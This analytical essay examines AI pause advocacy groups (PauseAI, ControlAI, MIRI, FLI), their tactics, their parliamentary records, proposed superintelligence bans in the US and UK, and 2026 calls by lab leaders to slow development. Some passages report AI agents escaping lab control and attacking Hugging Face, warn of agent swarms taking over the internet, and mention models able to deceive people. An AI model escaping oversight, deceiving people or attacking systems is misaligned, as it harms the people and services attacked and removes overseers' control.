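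This research most weakens the claim that groups campaign in public because decision-makers exclude them. That claim is a poor general rule even when the decision-makers are governments, the case researchers have tested best. The research also weakens the claim that the halt groups campaign publicly because they lack money for anything else, since groups with more resources tend to campaign publicly more. PauseAI has little money, but it uses many of the same tactics as much richer organisations.

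The studies support other parts of the position explanation. The type of organisation predicts its tactics in Denmark, in the five countries that Dür and Mateo studied and in campaigns against companies. Competition for members also matters. PauseAI and PauseAI US both depend on recruiting volunteers from people worried about AI, so some of their public activity may help sustain the organisations as well as put pressure on politicians. Activists who have nothing to offer a company also have reason to find somebody who can put pressure on it, whether or not the company will meet them.

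An organisation's type depends partly on what its founders believed. Someone who thought competition would defeat any lab that stopped alone would have good reason to found a group that lobbies for laws. A survey would then link the group's type to its lobbying, even though the founder's belief led to both. MIRI is an especially clear example because its leaders' beliefs changed before its type of organisation did.

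## What public campaigns have achieved so far

If public campaigns work, that could explain why the groups have continued them, but not why they started. Nobody had campaigned for a halt on any significant scale when FLI published its pause letter in March 2023 or when PauseAI held its first protest that May, so the groups had little to go by except opinion polls and research on movements with other aims.

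### Support in the polls

In April 2023, a few weeks after the letter, Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on some kinds of AI research. In *US Public Opinion of AI Policy and Risk*, they estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause and 25% would oppose it. The polling company YouGov had just found 58 to 61% support and 19 to 23% opposition, depending on the wording of the question. Elsey and Moss thought their more neutral wording might explain the difference, which was as much as ten points in support. Even in their poll, supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one.

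When people were asked which threat was most likely to cause human extinction, an estimated 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, a less encouraging result for anyone hoping to build a movement. People can sincerely favour a pause when a pollster brings it up and then not think about it again. A politician loses very few votes by ignoring a popular demand of this kind.

In FLI's 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agree that it is safe. This is limited evidence of support for a ban, because the 64% could include both people who want superintelligence banned forever and people who expect the labs to make it safe next year. Support could also fall once opponents of an actual ban started talking about delayed medicines and China taking the lead.

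Worry about AI doesn't easily turn into action. In a comment on the essay by da Rui and Fournes, a volunteer who co-founded PauseAI Australia recalled surveys in which about four fifths of Australians were concerned about AI's negative effects and about a fifth thought it might cause extinction within twenty years. Though plainly motivated, the volunteer took about six hours to write a first email to a politician.

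AI seems to matter more to American voters than it used to. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes possible 2028 presidential candidates rushing out proposals on AI in September, which suggests they think voters care about it. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI, and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed an order to speed up independent oversight of AI companies. But voters don't always worry about the same things as the halt groups. The report also cites a poll in which Americans had grown more concerned about AI's effect on the environment, and someone who objects to a data centre's power use may be content with a cleaner one.

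### Experiments on messages and protest

Some critics say talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people, they showed some participants headlines about catastrophic risks from AI and others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms.

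This is good news for MIRI and ControlAI, which talk about extinction directly. But participants started out much more concerned about immediate harms, which helps explain why PauseAI's latest international campaign is about jobs. Hoes and Gilardi studied worry rather than support for a halt, and a worried person may prefer safety tests.

The best experiments on protest concern causes other than AI. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff described protests by various movements, including animal rights and anti-abortion campaigns, to participants in six experiments. People supported a movement less when its protesters used tactics such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, mainly because they identified less with the protesters. In five of the six experiments they also became less favourable to the cause itself. Feinberg and colleagues call this a dilemma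 because extreme protests can still attract attention and pressure institutions.

An extreme group may nevertheless help its moderate allies. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments on the animal rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate group more when the same movement included a group with radical tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. If the result carries over to AI, MIRI's call for a worldwide shutdown won't by itself make a milder law look moderate.

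Participants in these experiments read short descriptions, whereas a real campaign lasts for years. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, used the weather to study a real one. The Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, and rain kept people at home in some places. Where it stayed dry, the rallies were bigger and the movement was stronger afterwards. Republicans won more votes there in the 2010 elections, and the local members of Congress voted more conservatively. Since the rain fell more or less at random, the rallies probably caused much of the difference. But the Tea Party, unlike PauseAI, had hundreds of thousands of participants and a major party ready to adopt its cause.

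Research on recruitment also suggests that majority support in polls isn't enough to bring people to protests. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in the American South. Everyone who applied already believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in knowing other participants and having organised before, and less in strength of conviction. PauseAI therefore focuses on training organisers who recruit people they know. If McAdam's finding applies to AI, another bestseller could persuade millions of readers without bringing many of them to protests.

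### ControlAI's record with lawmakers

ControlAI's British pilot in early 2025 won over more than a third of the parliamentarians it briefed. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, puts the rate among British lawmakers over a longer period at about one in two. By 5 May 2026, sixteen months after it began contacting politicians, the group had 125 supporters, 93 in the two houses at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff did the work, starting with no parliamentary contacts.

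lgonza and a co-author report these totals in a comparison of ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns. They put the later rate at 48.5%, counting only politicians who didn't already support the campaign when they met ControlAI. That is impressive, because many of these politicians had never heard of the risk before the meeting. However, politicians who accept a stranger's invitation to discuss human extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who don't reply, so ControlAI can't expect half of the rest to sign.

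The 125 supporters are also a small share of the country's lawmakers. lgonza and the co-author put them at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but they seem to have divided all 125 by the membership of Westminster alone. Without the devolved politicians, the remaining 93 supporters make up about 6.6% of Westminster's members. They are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so roughly 46 of the 650 MPs (7%) had signed.

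The statement they signed asks for less than a ban. It mentions the risk of extinction, says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and asks Britain to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful systems. A politician who only wants licences and safety tests could sign it, so not all 125 signatories necessarily support a halt.

lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. Whether that is true depends on whom one counts. The table below counts only MPs, for the campaigns where this is possible:

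| Campaign | Aim | MPs who signed | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask, 2005 | A climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | A referendum on the EU | 87 | 1 year | 3–5 | 7.3 |
| ControlAI, 2024 | Regulation of powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | About 3 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, 2020 | A further climate law | 192 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 2.9 |

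Among the four campaigns that collected MPs' signatures, ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. The other five campaigns collected different things, such as pledges from voters or signatures from local councillors. ControlAI's record looks better when peers are included, since they make up half of its supporters at Westminster. But peers never face an election, so they risk less by signing than MPs do, and their signatures are not evidence of what voters want.

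ControlAI's defenders can fairly say that the other campaigns had easier subjects. According to the comparison, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge began, and climate change was already a familiar concern when the Big Ask began in 2005. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator in the world, US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about extinction from AI. The Big Ask also asked MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little.

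The comparison isn't independent. Members of Torchbearer Community wrote it, and some ControlAI staff helped to found that group, which works with ControlAI. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The writers disclose all this. They also chose the eight campaigns and judged how new and demanding each request was, and much of their argument depends on those judgements. It is also impossible to tell how many of the 125 would have become worried without a briefing, because AI was constantly in the news during those sixteen months.

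The Big Ask, a climate campaign run by Friends of the Earth, is also a reason to take PauseAI's strategy seriously. It got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and built a coalition of more than 100 organisations. The government announced a climate bill within 18 months, and it became law in 2008. But large numbers don't guarantee results. In a later climate campaign, Greenpeace's volunteers knocked on 50,000 doors and collected 223,737 pledges from voters, yet lgonza and the co-author report that this led to only modest engagement with politicians.

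ControlAI's British subscribers have so far sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which brought in an estimated 5 to 10 of the campaign's 125 supporters among them. That is one supporter for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with one for every two briefings. Emails may also make politicians more willing to accept a briefing or to vote for a bill later, which the estimate doesn't include. Across Britain and the United States, Miotti counts more than 160,000 messages from about 30,000 people.

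ControlAI's campaign has reached few of the people who run the government. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, British ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, Google and its AI lab had 37 meetings, while everyone outside the industry had 28 in total. Meetings don't prove influence, and ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers. It had also briefed the prime minister's office. Still, a bill that the British government opposes almost never becomes law, so ControlAI's 93 supporters in Parliament matter mainly if they can change a minister's mind.

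### PauseAI's record on a small budget

With its $600,000, PauseAI maintains national groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people apply to volunteer each month. A handful of people attended its first protest in 2023. In February 2026, 300 people marched in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta, and the BBC covered the march.

If the highest estimate for November's London march is right, attendance more than tripled in nine months. At that rate, a march of a million people would still be over four years away, which would be too late if the labs built superintelligence before 2030. PauseAI therefore needs the sudden event its leaders are counting on.

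Its contacts with politicians have been useful, though on a small scale. Eight of the European Parliament's 720 members attended its conference in Brussels, including Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act. According to da Rui and Fournes, the event led him to suggest extending the code of practice for AI developers towards limiting development above certain levels of capability. The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and collected 152 professors' signatures for a statement on red lines.

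Most of these results come from PauseAI's own account, but the official record confirms one of its contributions. In December 2025, an MP opened a debate on AI safety in the British Parliament by thanking two people from PauseAI for helping to prepare it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). This help didn't amount to a policy change, but it shows that a volunteer movement can do work that people usually associate with professional lobbyists.

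PauseAI has achieved good results for the money it has spent. Ten times the money might not bring ten times the result, because the first volunteers were probably the keenest, and later ones may need more persuading and more paid staff to organise them. Fournes is nonetheless more than 80% confident that a tenfold increase would produce a large and effective movement within two years.

### Angry rhetoric and borrowed grievances

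Critics often object that mass movements become hostile or are taken over by other causes, and PauseAI's leaders expect both dangers. They plan to publicly disown any group that advocates violence, and they think failing to do so quickly could be catastrophic for the movement. Chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that the central organisation can withdraw.

These safeguards don't cover PauseAI US, which shares the name but is independent. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's essay, a person active in AI policy complained that Holly Elmore had repeatedly attacked him for attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present. He said he would never give to PauseAI US while Elmore was associated with it. He also would not give to PauseAI while it kept the same name and did not describe how closely the two organisations had once been linked. PauseAI US's development director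 replied that people who join AI companies otherwise hear mostly praise on social media. Another commenter read Elmore's posts, liked many of them and considered donating.

Research on radical flanks gives some support to both sides. A harsh group can make a gentler one look reasonable, but only if people can tell them apart. Another commenter argued that the public never will, because whatever one PauseAI does affects how people see the other. The experiments may not apply to Elmore's group at all, since it uses harsh words rather than violence or vandalism. The damage is easier to see among professionals, some of whom now find it hard to work with either organisation.

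Campaigning on other concerns about AI helps the movement for a pause grow but makes it harder to steer. PauseAI organised the February march with groups that campaign about AI's present harms, and it says that people who came for those reasons came to support a pause at the assembly afterwards. Its French chapter used the campaign about jobs to recruit six partner organisations and hold simultaneous demonstrations in three places. Many of these new supporters might stop campaigning if a government protected their jobs but let the labs continue developing AI.

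The critics who feared that the industry would capture the movement's demands cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American agency created in the nineteenth century to control the railways. Many historians think it came to serve the railways instead. Quiet lobbying could also produce a regulator that the industry captures, so anyone who thinks some regulation is necessary has to accept that risk and design the agency to resist it.

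### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its Astra model the same day. They published the bill on 23 September. It has three main parts:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence;
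- an immediate pause on advanced AI, which would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and had set clear rules;
- an instruction to the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

The pause in Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). PauseAI proposed the same threshold in 2024, and it is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The pause could also be much shorter than the one MIRI wants, because ending it doesn't depend on solving alignment. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

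*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, might ban more than superintelligence. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and a court could decide that the best current models already do. The bill also bans certain warning signs, including the abilities to deceive people and to help design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Existing models have shown some of these abilities, so lawmakers would probably have to rewrite the definitions before they could pass the bill.

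The Associated Press gave the bill long odds in Congress, where Republicans controlled both houses. Roll Call reports that President Trump had just repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach.

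Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* describes the Democrats' November victory as seismic. A friendlier Congress could at least hold hearings. But unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto any bill that passed, and overriding him would take two thirds of both houses.

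Partisanship is a serious obstacle, though AI doesn't yet divide Americans neatly by party. Sanders attended an AI conference in September alongside Steve Bannon, but he and Casar, the two sponsors of his bill, are both leading progressives. According to Common Dreams, on the day they announced it, a Democrat and a Republican jointly introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would only create voluntary guidelines for using AI agents. For now, Democrats and Republicans seem to find it easier to cooperate on weak measures than on strong ones.

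The halt groups can claim some influence over the bill, but they can't claim to have caused it. A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted both FLI's pause letter and the call for a prohibition that FLI organised. FLI's texts had therefore reached the office six months before the ban appeared, and they gave the senator respectable scientists to cite. The ban on warning signs also resembles ControlAI's proposal to prohibit the precursors of superintelligence.

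When the sponsors explained their reasons in September, however, they named none of the four groups. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cited AI agents that had escaped the labs' control. It also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their models became too dangerous, and accused the companies of doing nothing meaningful to keep them. The labs' own accidents and broken promises may have helped the bill more than any campaign did, although campaigners had prepared people to see those accidents as warnings.

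Current lab employees also endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking for himself, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the present course. The bill gave worried employees something specific to endorse, which a public campaign can sometimes do more easily than private persuasion.

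The bill also takes up the groups' demand without first securing the international agreement that their founders thought made it safe. It would stop American labs at once and seek foreign partners afterwards, whereas MIRI wants the United States and China to stop together. PauseAI lists "West pauses, China wins" among the ways its movement could fail. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

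### The British bill

ControlAI's part in the British bill is much clearer. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems, which is almost exactly the wording of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a full draft that the group hosts on its site.

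In March, Sobel had drafted a smaller measure with ControlAI's help, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment, which is close to the off-switch MIRI asks for. In January, a peer had asked the government to recognise the threat of extinction, keep superintelligence from being developed in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The following month, a minister told the Lords that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, and pointed to the AI Security Institute's work on assessing serious risks (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

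Three days after Sobel introduced his bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back it. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service and members of at least four parties. The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures on ControlAI's earlier statement, but its signatories make up only about 5% of the two houses.

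The government refused to back a ban on superintelligent AI. Sobel had introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but leaves little time for debate. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November. In *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, Figueiredo (2026) thought it unlikely to become law but reported that ministers were considering narrower measures against national security risks. Such measures may be the bill's most realistic benefit. A government under pressure to ban something can adopt a smaller measure and still look responsive, and ControlAI would then have to decide whether to welcome it.

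In Britain, ControlAI went from its first contacts with politicians to a bill in Parliament in 21 months. Its plan worked as intended until a government had to give something up. Bricmont had described the same obstacle to PauseAI in Brussels.

### Canada and the Manchester Compact

One ControlAI employee met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in nine months. Miotti says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk, where he, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of FLI testified. lgonza and the co-author also mention a new Canadian campaign to prohibit superintelligence, which has not yet led to a law. Canada's support would matter mostly for a treaty, because Canada could be one of the first countries to ask others to join.

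The British letter had also asked Burnham to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, beginning with "a coalition of the willing". At the time, his government had not settled its own policy. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described it in October as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

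On 30 November, Burnham announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek an agreement on AI, which he called the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the Prime Minister's Office, lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said people must always keep control of it. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a British law on AI.

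Burnham's language is close to what the halt groups have been saying for years, and he chose the forum that ControlAI's supporters had suggested eleven weeks earlier. These campaigners may well have influenced him. But a parliamentary committee had called for a British AI law in September, and by then some lab leaders were also asking for government action. Without records of how Burnham's office made the decision, nobody can tell how much each of them contributed to it.

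The Compact is the only one of these initiatives that a government has proposed, so it has the best chance of producing something. It is also the furthest from a halt, since its four subjects include neither a ban on superintelligence nor a limit on training. A G20 agreement would need the consent of both Trump and the Chinese government. If Burnham gets one, it will probably be because it requires much less of each of them than the letter called for.

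## How the groups responded when lab leaders asked for a slowdown

Between June and November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI came to agree with part of what the halt groups had wanted for years. This change allows a rough test of the three explanations for the groups' strategy. If distrust explains it, the groups will reject anything unenforced. If the race explains it, they will welcome binding global rules from anyone. If their position explains it, they will cooperate once a channel opens.

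### From an option to pause to a call to slow down

Anthropic was the first of the labs to raise the idea of a slowdown, on 4 June. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, reported in *When AI builds itself* that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code. They warned that AI might eventually design its own successors without human help (recursive self-improvement), and that people might then lose control of it. They wanted the world to have the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" while society and alignment research caught up. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

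OpenAI followed four days later, when Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". But in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) also listed an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals. They thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, and argued that alignment research also needed AI's help.

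In July, OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Altman said on a podcast afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 28 July, lab employees published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

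By the next day 1,224 people had signed, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and both companies had endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a count in which 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed and thought survival depended on a coordinated slowdown, while a colleague who also signed opposed stopping. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories as saying "they don't want a pause".

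In September the requests became more urgent. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki called for "extreme caution". On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that he feared a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

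Amodei proposed three steps. First, every lab would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing this at once. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down.

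On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would require labs to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. It would also let the government block a release or training run that endangered the public. For the first 60 to 90 days, a lab couldn't use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly. But Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

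### ControlAI's case that nobody had asked for a pause

ControlAI answered the June posts the day after OpenAI's appeared. In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, the group objected to news reports that made the posts sound like calls for a pause. For example, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause, though only if several leading labs in several countries agreed to it.

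ControlAI's first complaint is that the companies were deliberately vague. They supported having an option to slow down but didn't ask anyone to slow down, and neither company specified what would make it use the option. A company that mentions many possible risks and benefits without committing itself can later claim to have been right about whichever ones turn out to matter.

ControlAI also accuses the companies of expressing concern to worried employees, journalists and politicians while telling investors and technology enthusiasts that development will speed up. When CNN asked Clark whether the industry should slow down or pause, he said of Anthropic's technology, "We're going to keep building it." Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was important, but by 2025 OpenAI was warning that regulation would make America lose its edge over China. OpenAI spent 2025 trying to override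 state AI laws, and in spring 2026 it endorsed legislation in Illinois, including a bill that would largely shield it from liability.

ControlAI contrasts the vague language about slowing down with how plainly both companies described their work on recursive self-improvement, which it regards as the most direct path to superintelligence. It notes that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has called allowing recursive self-improvement the "ultimate risk". ControlAI therefore advises readers to judge the labs by their actions and their unequivocal statements. It compares the labs to tobacco companies, whose more skilful lobbyists expressed deep concern about the product and promised to keep selling it responsibly.

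ControlAI was right that neither company had asked for a pause, but it left out the most specific sentence in Anthropic's post, about what Anthropic expected to do if its rivals verifiably stopped. An expectation is weaker than a promise, but the public learns more from it than from general support for having an option, and campaigners can hold the company to it.

The evidence about different audiences is harder to interpret. Anthropic had confidentially filed paperwork to sell shares the week before its post, so it had a reason to impress investors. But an honest lab in the trust dilemma would also keep building while its rivals did, and say that it would stop if they stopped. Clark's answer on CNN is consistent with either deceit or competition between labs. OpenAI's changing positions on regulation are better evidence for ControlAI's argument, because competition doesn't explain why a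 company would ask for rules and then oppose them when they would bind its rivals too.

The complaint about self-improvement has the most support. The Next Web reports that the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at customer prices.

ControlAI also thought Amodei might oppose a pause less often in public, and it expected the companies to keep going at full speed. Amodei has since explicitly rejected a pause. Both companies have held back some training, so ControlAI was too pessimistic about what the labs would do, though the interruptions were short and work on self-improvement continued.

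### The labs' reasons for not slowing down alone

Favaro and Clark accept that a single lab could pause immediately, but they think this would accomplish little because another lab would take the lead, and if that lab were less cautious, everyone could end up less safe. They think a worthwhile pause needs several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. The parties would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

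Anthropic's argument is nearly the same as MIRI's race argument, and it cites one of the precedents in MIRI's draft treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The two groups differ mostly on how hard inspection would be. Favaro and Clark stress that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, while MIRI's draft would have inspectors track the chips, which are harder to hide than the computation. Anthropic said it would research verification and talk with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other labs.

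Some powerful people thought the labs were making excuses. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Amodei to "go ahead" and stop pretending to need permission. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. Sacks has a point about the first of Amodei's steps, since Anthropic could admit outside evaluators without anyone's help, but he doesn't address the problem of rivals who carry on.

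Johnson wanted the heads of the labs to meet the president, and groups that want a halt have nothing like that access. Amodei and his colleagues had excellent access to the government but still published essays and signed an open letter. Like the Danish groups that lobbied and campaigned at the same time, the lab leaders combined private contacts with public appeals. This suggests that lack of access isn't the only reason people demand rules in public.

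### How MIRI and PauseAI used the opening

MIRI treated the June post as an opportunity. In its newsletter, it accurately reported that Anthropic had supported the option to pause, noted the strong media coverage, and urged readers to ask their political representatives to support an international halt. ControlAI warned people against treating the same post as a win. Both groups still called for governments to stop the labs.

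Nate Soares of MIRI commented on the July letter clause by clause, and Mowshowitz reproduces his comments. Soares was glad the letter existed and praised its warning that AI research could accelerate beyond human control, but he disliked the opening about a better future. He argued that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge was likely to collapse, nobody would begin a statement about it by praising the shorter commute. He also doubted that security measures could contain a self-improving superintelligence.

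Soares would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. FLI also had to choose between a stronger demand and more signatories when it wrote its statements. One person who sometimes speaks to policymakers commented that public statements like the July letter are very useful because they give officials cover to act. A weak statement with important signatories can therefore help a group that wants something much stronger.

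In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that AI was moving far faster than political institutions. Soares thought the essay was worse than Anthropic's post because it buried the loss of control in a single line. Alex Amadori of ControlAI objected that Amodei wanted to restrict the deployment of dangerous models, when the world needed to restrict their development. He added that a coalition of democracies would not end the race or the danger of war. A reader defended Amodei, pointing out that he had asked for binding tests modelled on aircraft safety.

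After the July letter, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, also shared some of its research on the tools the signatories wanted. One finding is that inspectors could reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if its developer reported enough information. This would help with the repeat runs in MIRI's draft treaty.

PauseAI concentrated on the public. In September its chief executive, Fournes, urged people who work on AI safety to spend the next few days contacting journalists and politicians and joining protests (*Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*). He said the events that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had created this opportunity. He wanted President Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, Andy Burnham to host a summit on one, and other governments to act within their own borders and put pressure on the United States. He asked nothing of the labs,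 which he called "unaccountable US tech giants".

Fournes has written elsewhere that a large movement would help win several policies besides a pause, including verification and "the capacity to pause", which is close to what the July signatories requested. PauseAI could therefore support their smaller proposal without giving up its own demand.

FLI also demands more than Amodei does. Its prohibition would make labs wait for scientific agreement and public support. Amodei agrees that society must have a say, but his law wouldn't require this. He and FLI are closest on self-improvement, because his waiting period would temporarily impose the kind of limit that FLI's Mark Brakel had called for in September, for a few months at a time.

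### How much time a slowdown should buy

Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, while the halt MIRI wants might last decades. Their timelines differ because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Amodei believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

| | Amodei's proposals | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
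| Training of stronger models | Continues, more slowly and under supervision | Stops above a fixed amount of computing |
| First countries to be bound | The United States | The United States and China together |
| America's lead over China | Kept, partly through export controls | Given up |
| Time wanted for alignment | A year or two | Possibly decades |

Other supporters of a pause made similar criticisms of the November plan. Lifland welcomes its risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. But his forecasting group estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. The long slowdown he wants would far outlast America's lead over China, so he thinks it would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research first to show China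 that the United States was serious, and then negotiate.

Anthropic itself has adopted only a 14-day wait, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after seeing the 14-day offer, and he thinks the driver has to stop.

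That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's experiment but less fair to the proposed law. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, and the government could block training altogether. Both a halt and MIRI's off-switch would need powers like these. The halt groups therefore have a reason to support the law even if they think its initial settings are far too weak. But an agency set up to keep development going at a safe pace might never use its strongest powers.

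Amodei also argues that FLI's proposed pause made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers couldn't have learned much from them about aligning stronger ones. He may be right about technical research, but he overlooks diplomacy. His own company noted in June that earlier inspection systems took decades to build, and that the world doesn't have that long for AI. Governments couldn't have built one during FLI's six-month pause, but they could have started three years earlier.

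### Comparing the replies with the predictions

ControlAI's reply in June fits the distrust explanation. Under the race explanation, ControlAI would also have found the posts inadequate, since an unenforced statement is of little use even from an honest lab. But it went further and accused the companies of deliberate misdirection, which requires a low opinion of their honesty. ControlAI also had a tactical reason to make the accusation. Politicians who believe the labs are about to slow down on their own will see less need for a law, so a group campaigning for a ban would want to correct the headlines whatever it thought of Amodei. Eleven days after Amodei's September essay, Miotti called on governments to prohibit superintelligence, repeating a demand that the labs still hadn't met.

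MIRI's replies fit the race explanation better than the distrust explanation. It gave Anthropic credit for supporting an option to pause, welcomed the July letter despite its wording, and supplied research on verification, which matters most to someone who thinks labs and countries can't stop unless they can check on each other. But Soares accused the signatories of lacking candour, so MIRI's trust in the labs is limited. PauseAI's call for a treaty fits both explanations, because Fournes distrusts the companies but would need a treaty even if he trusted them.

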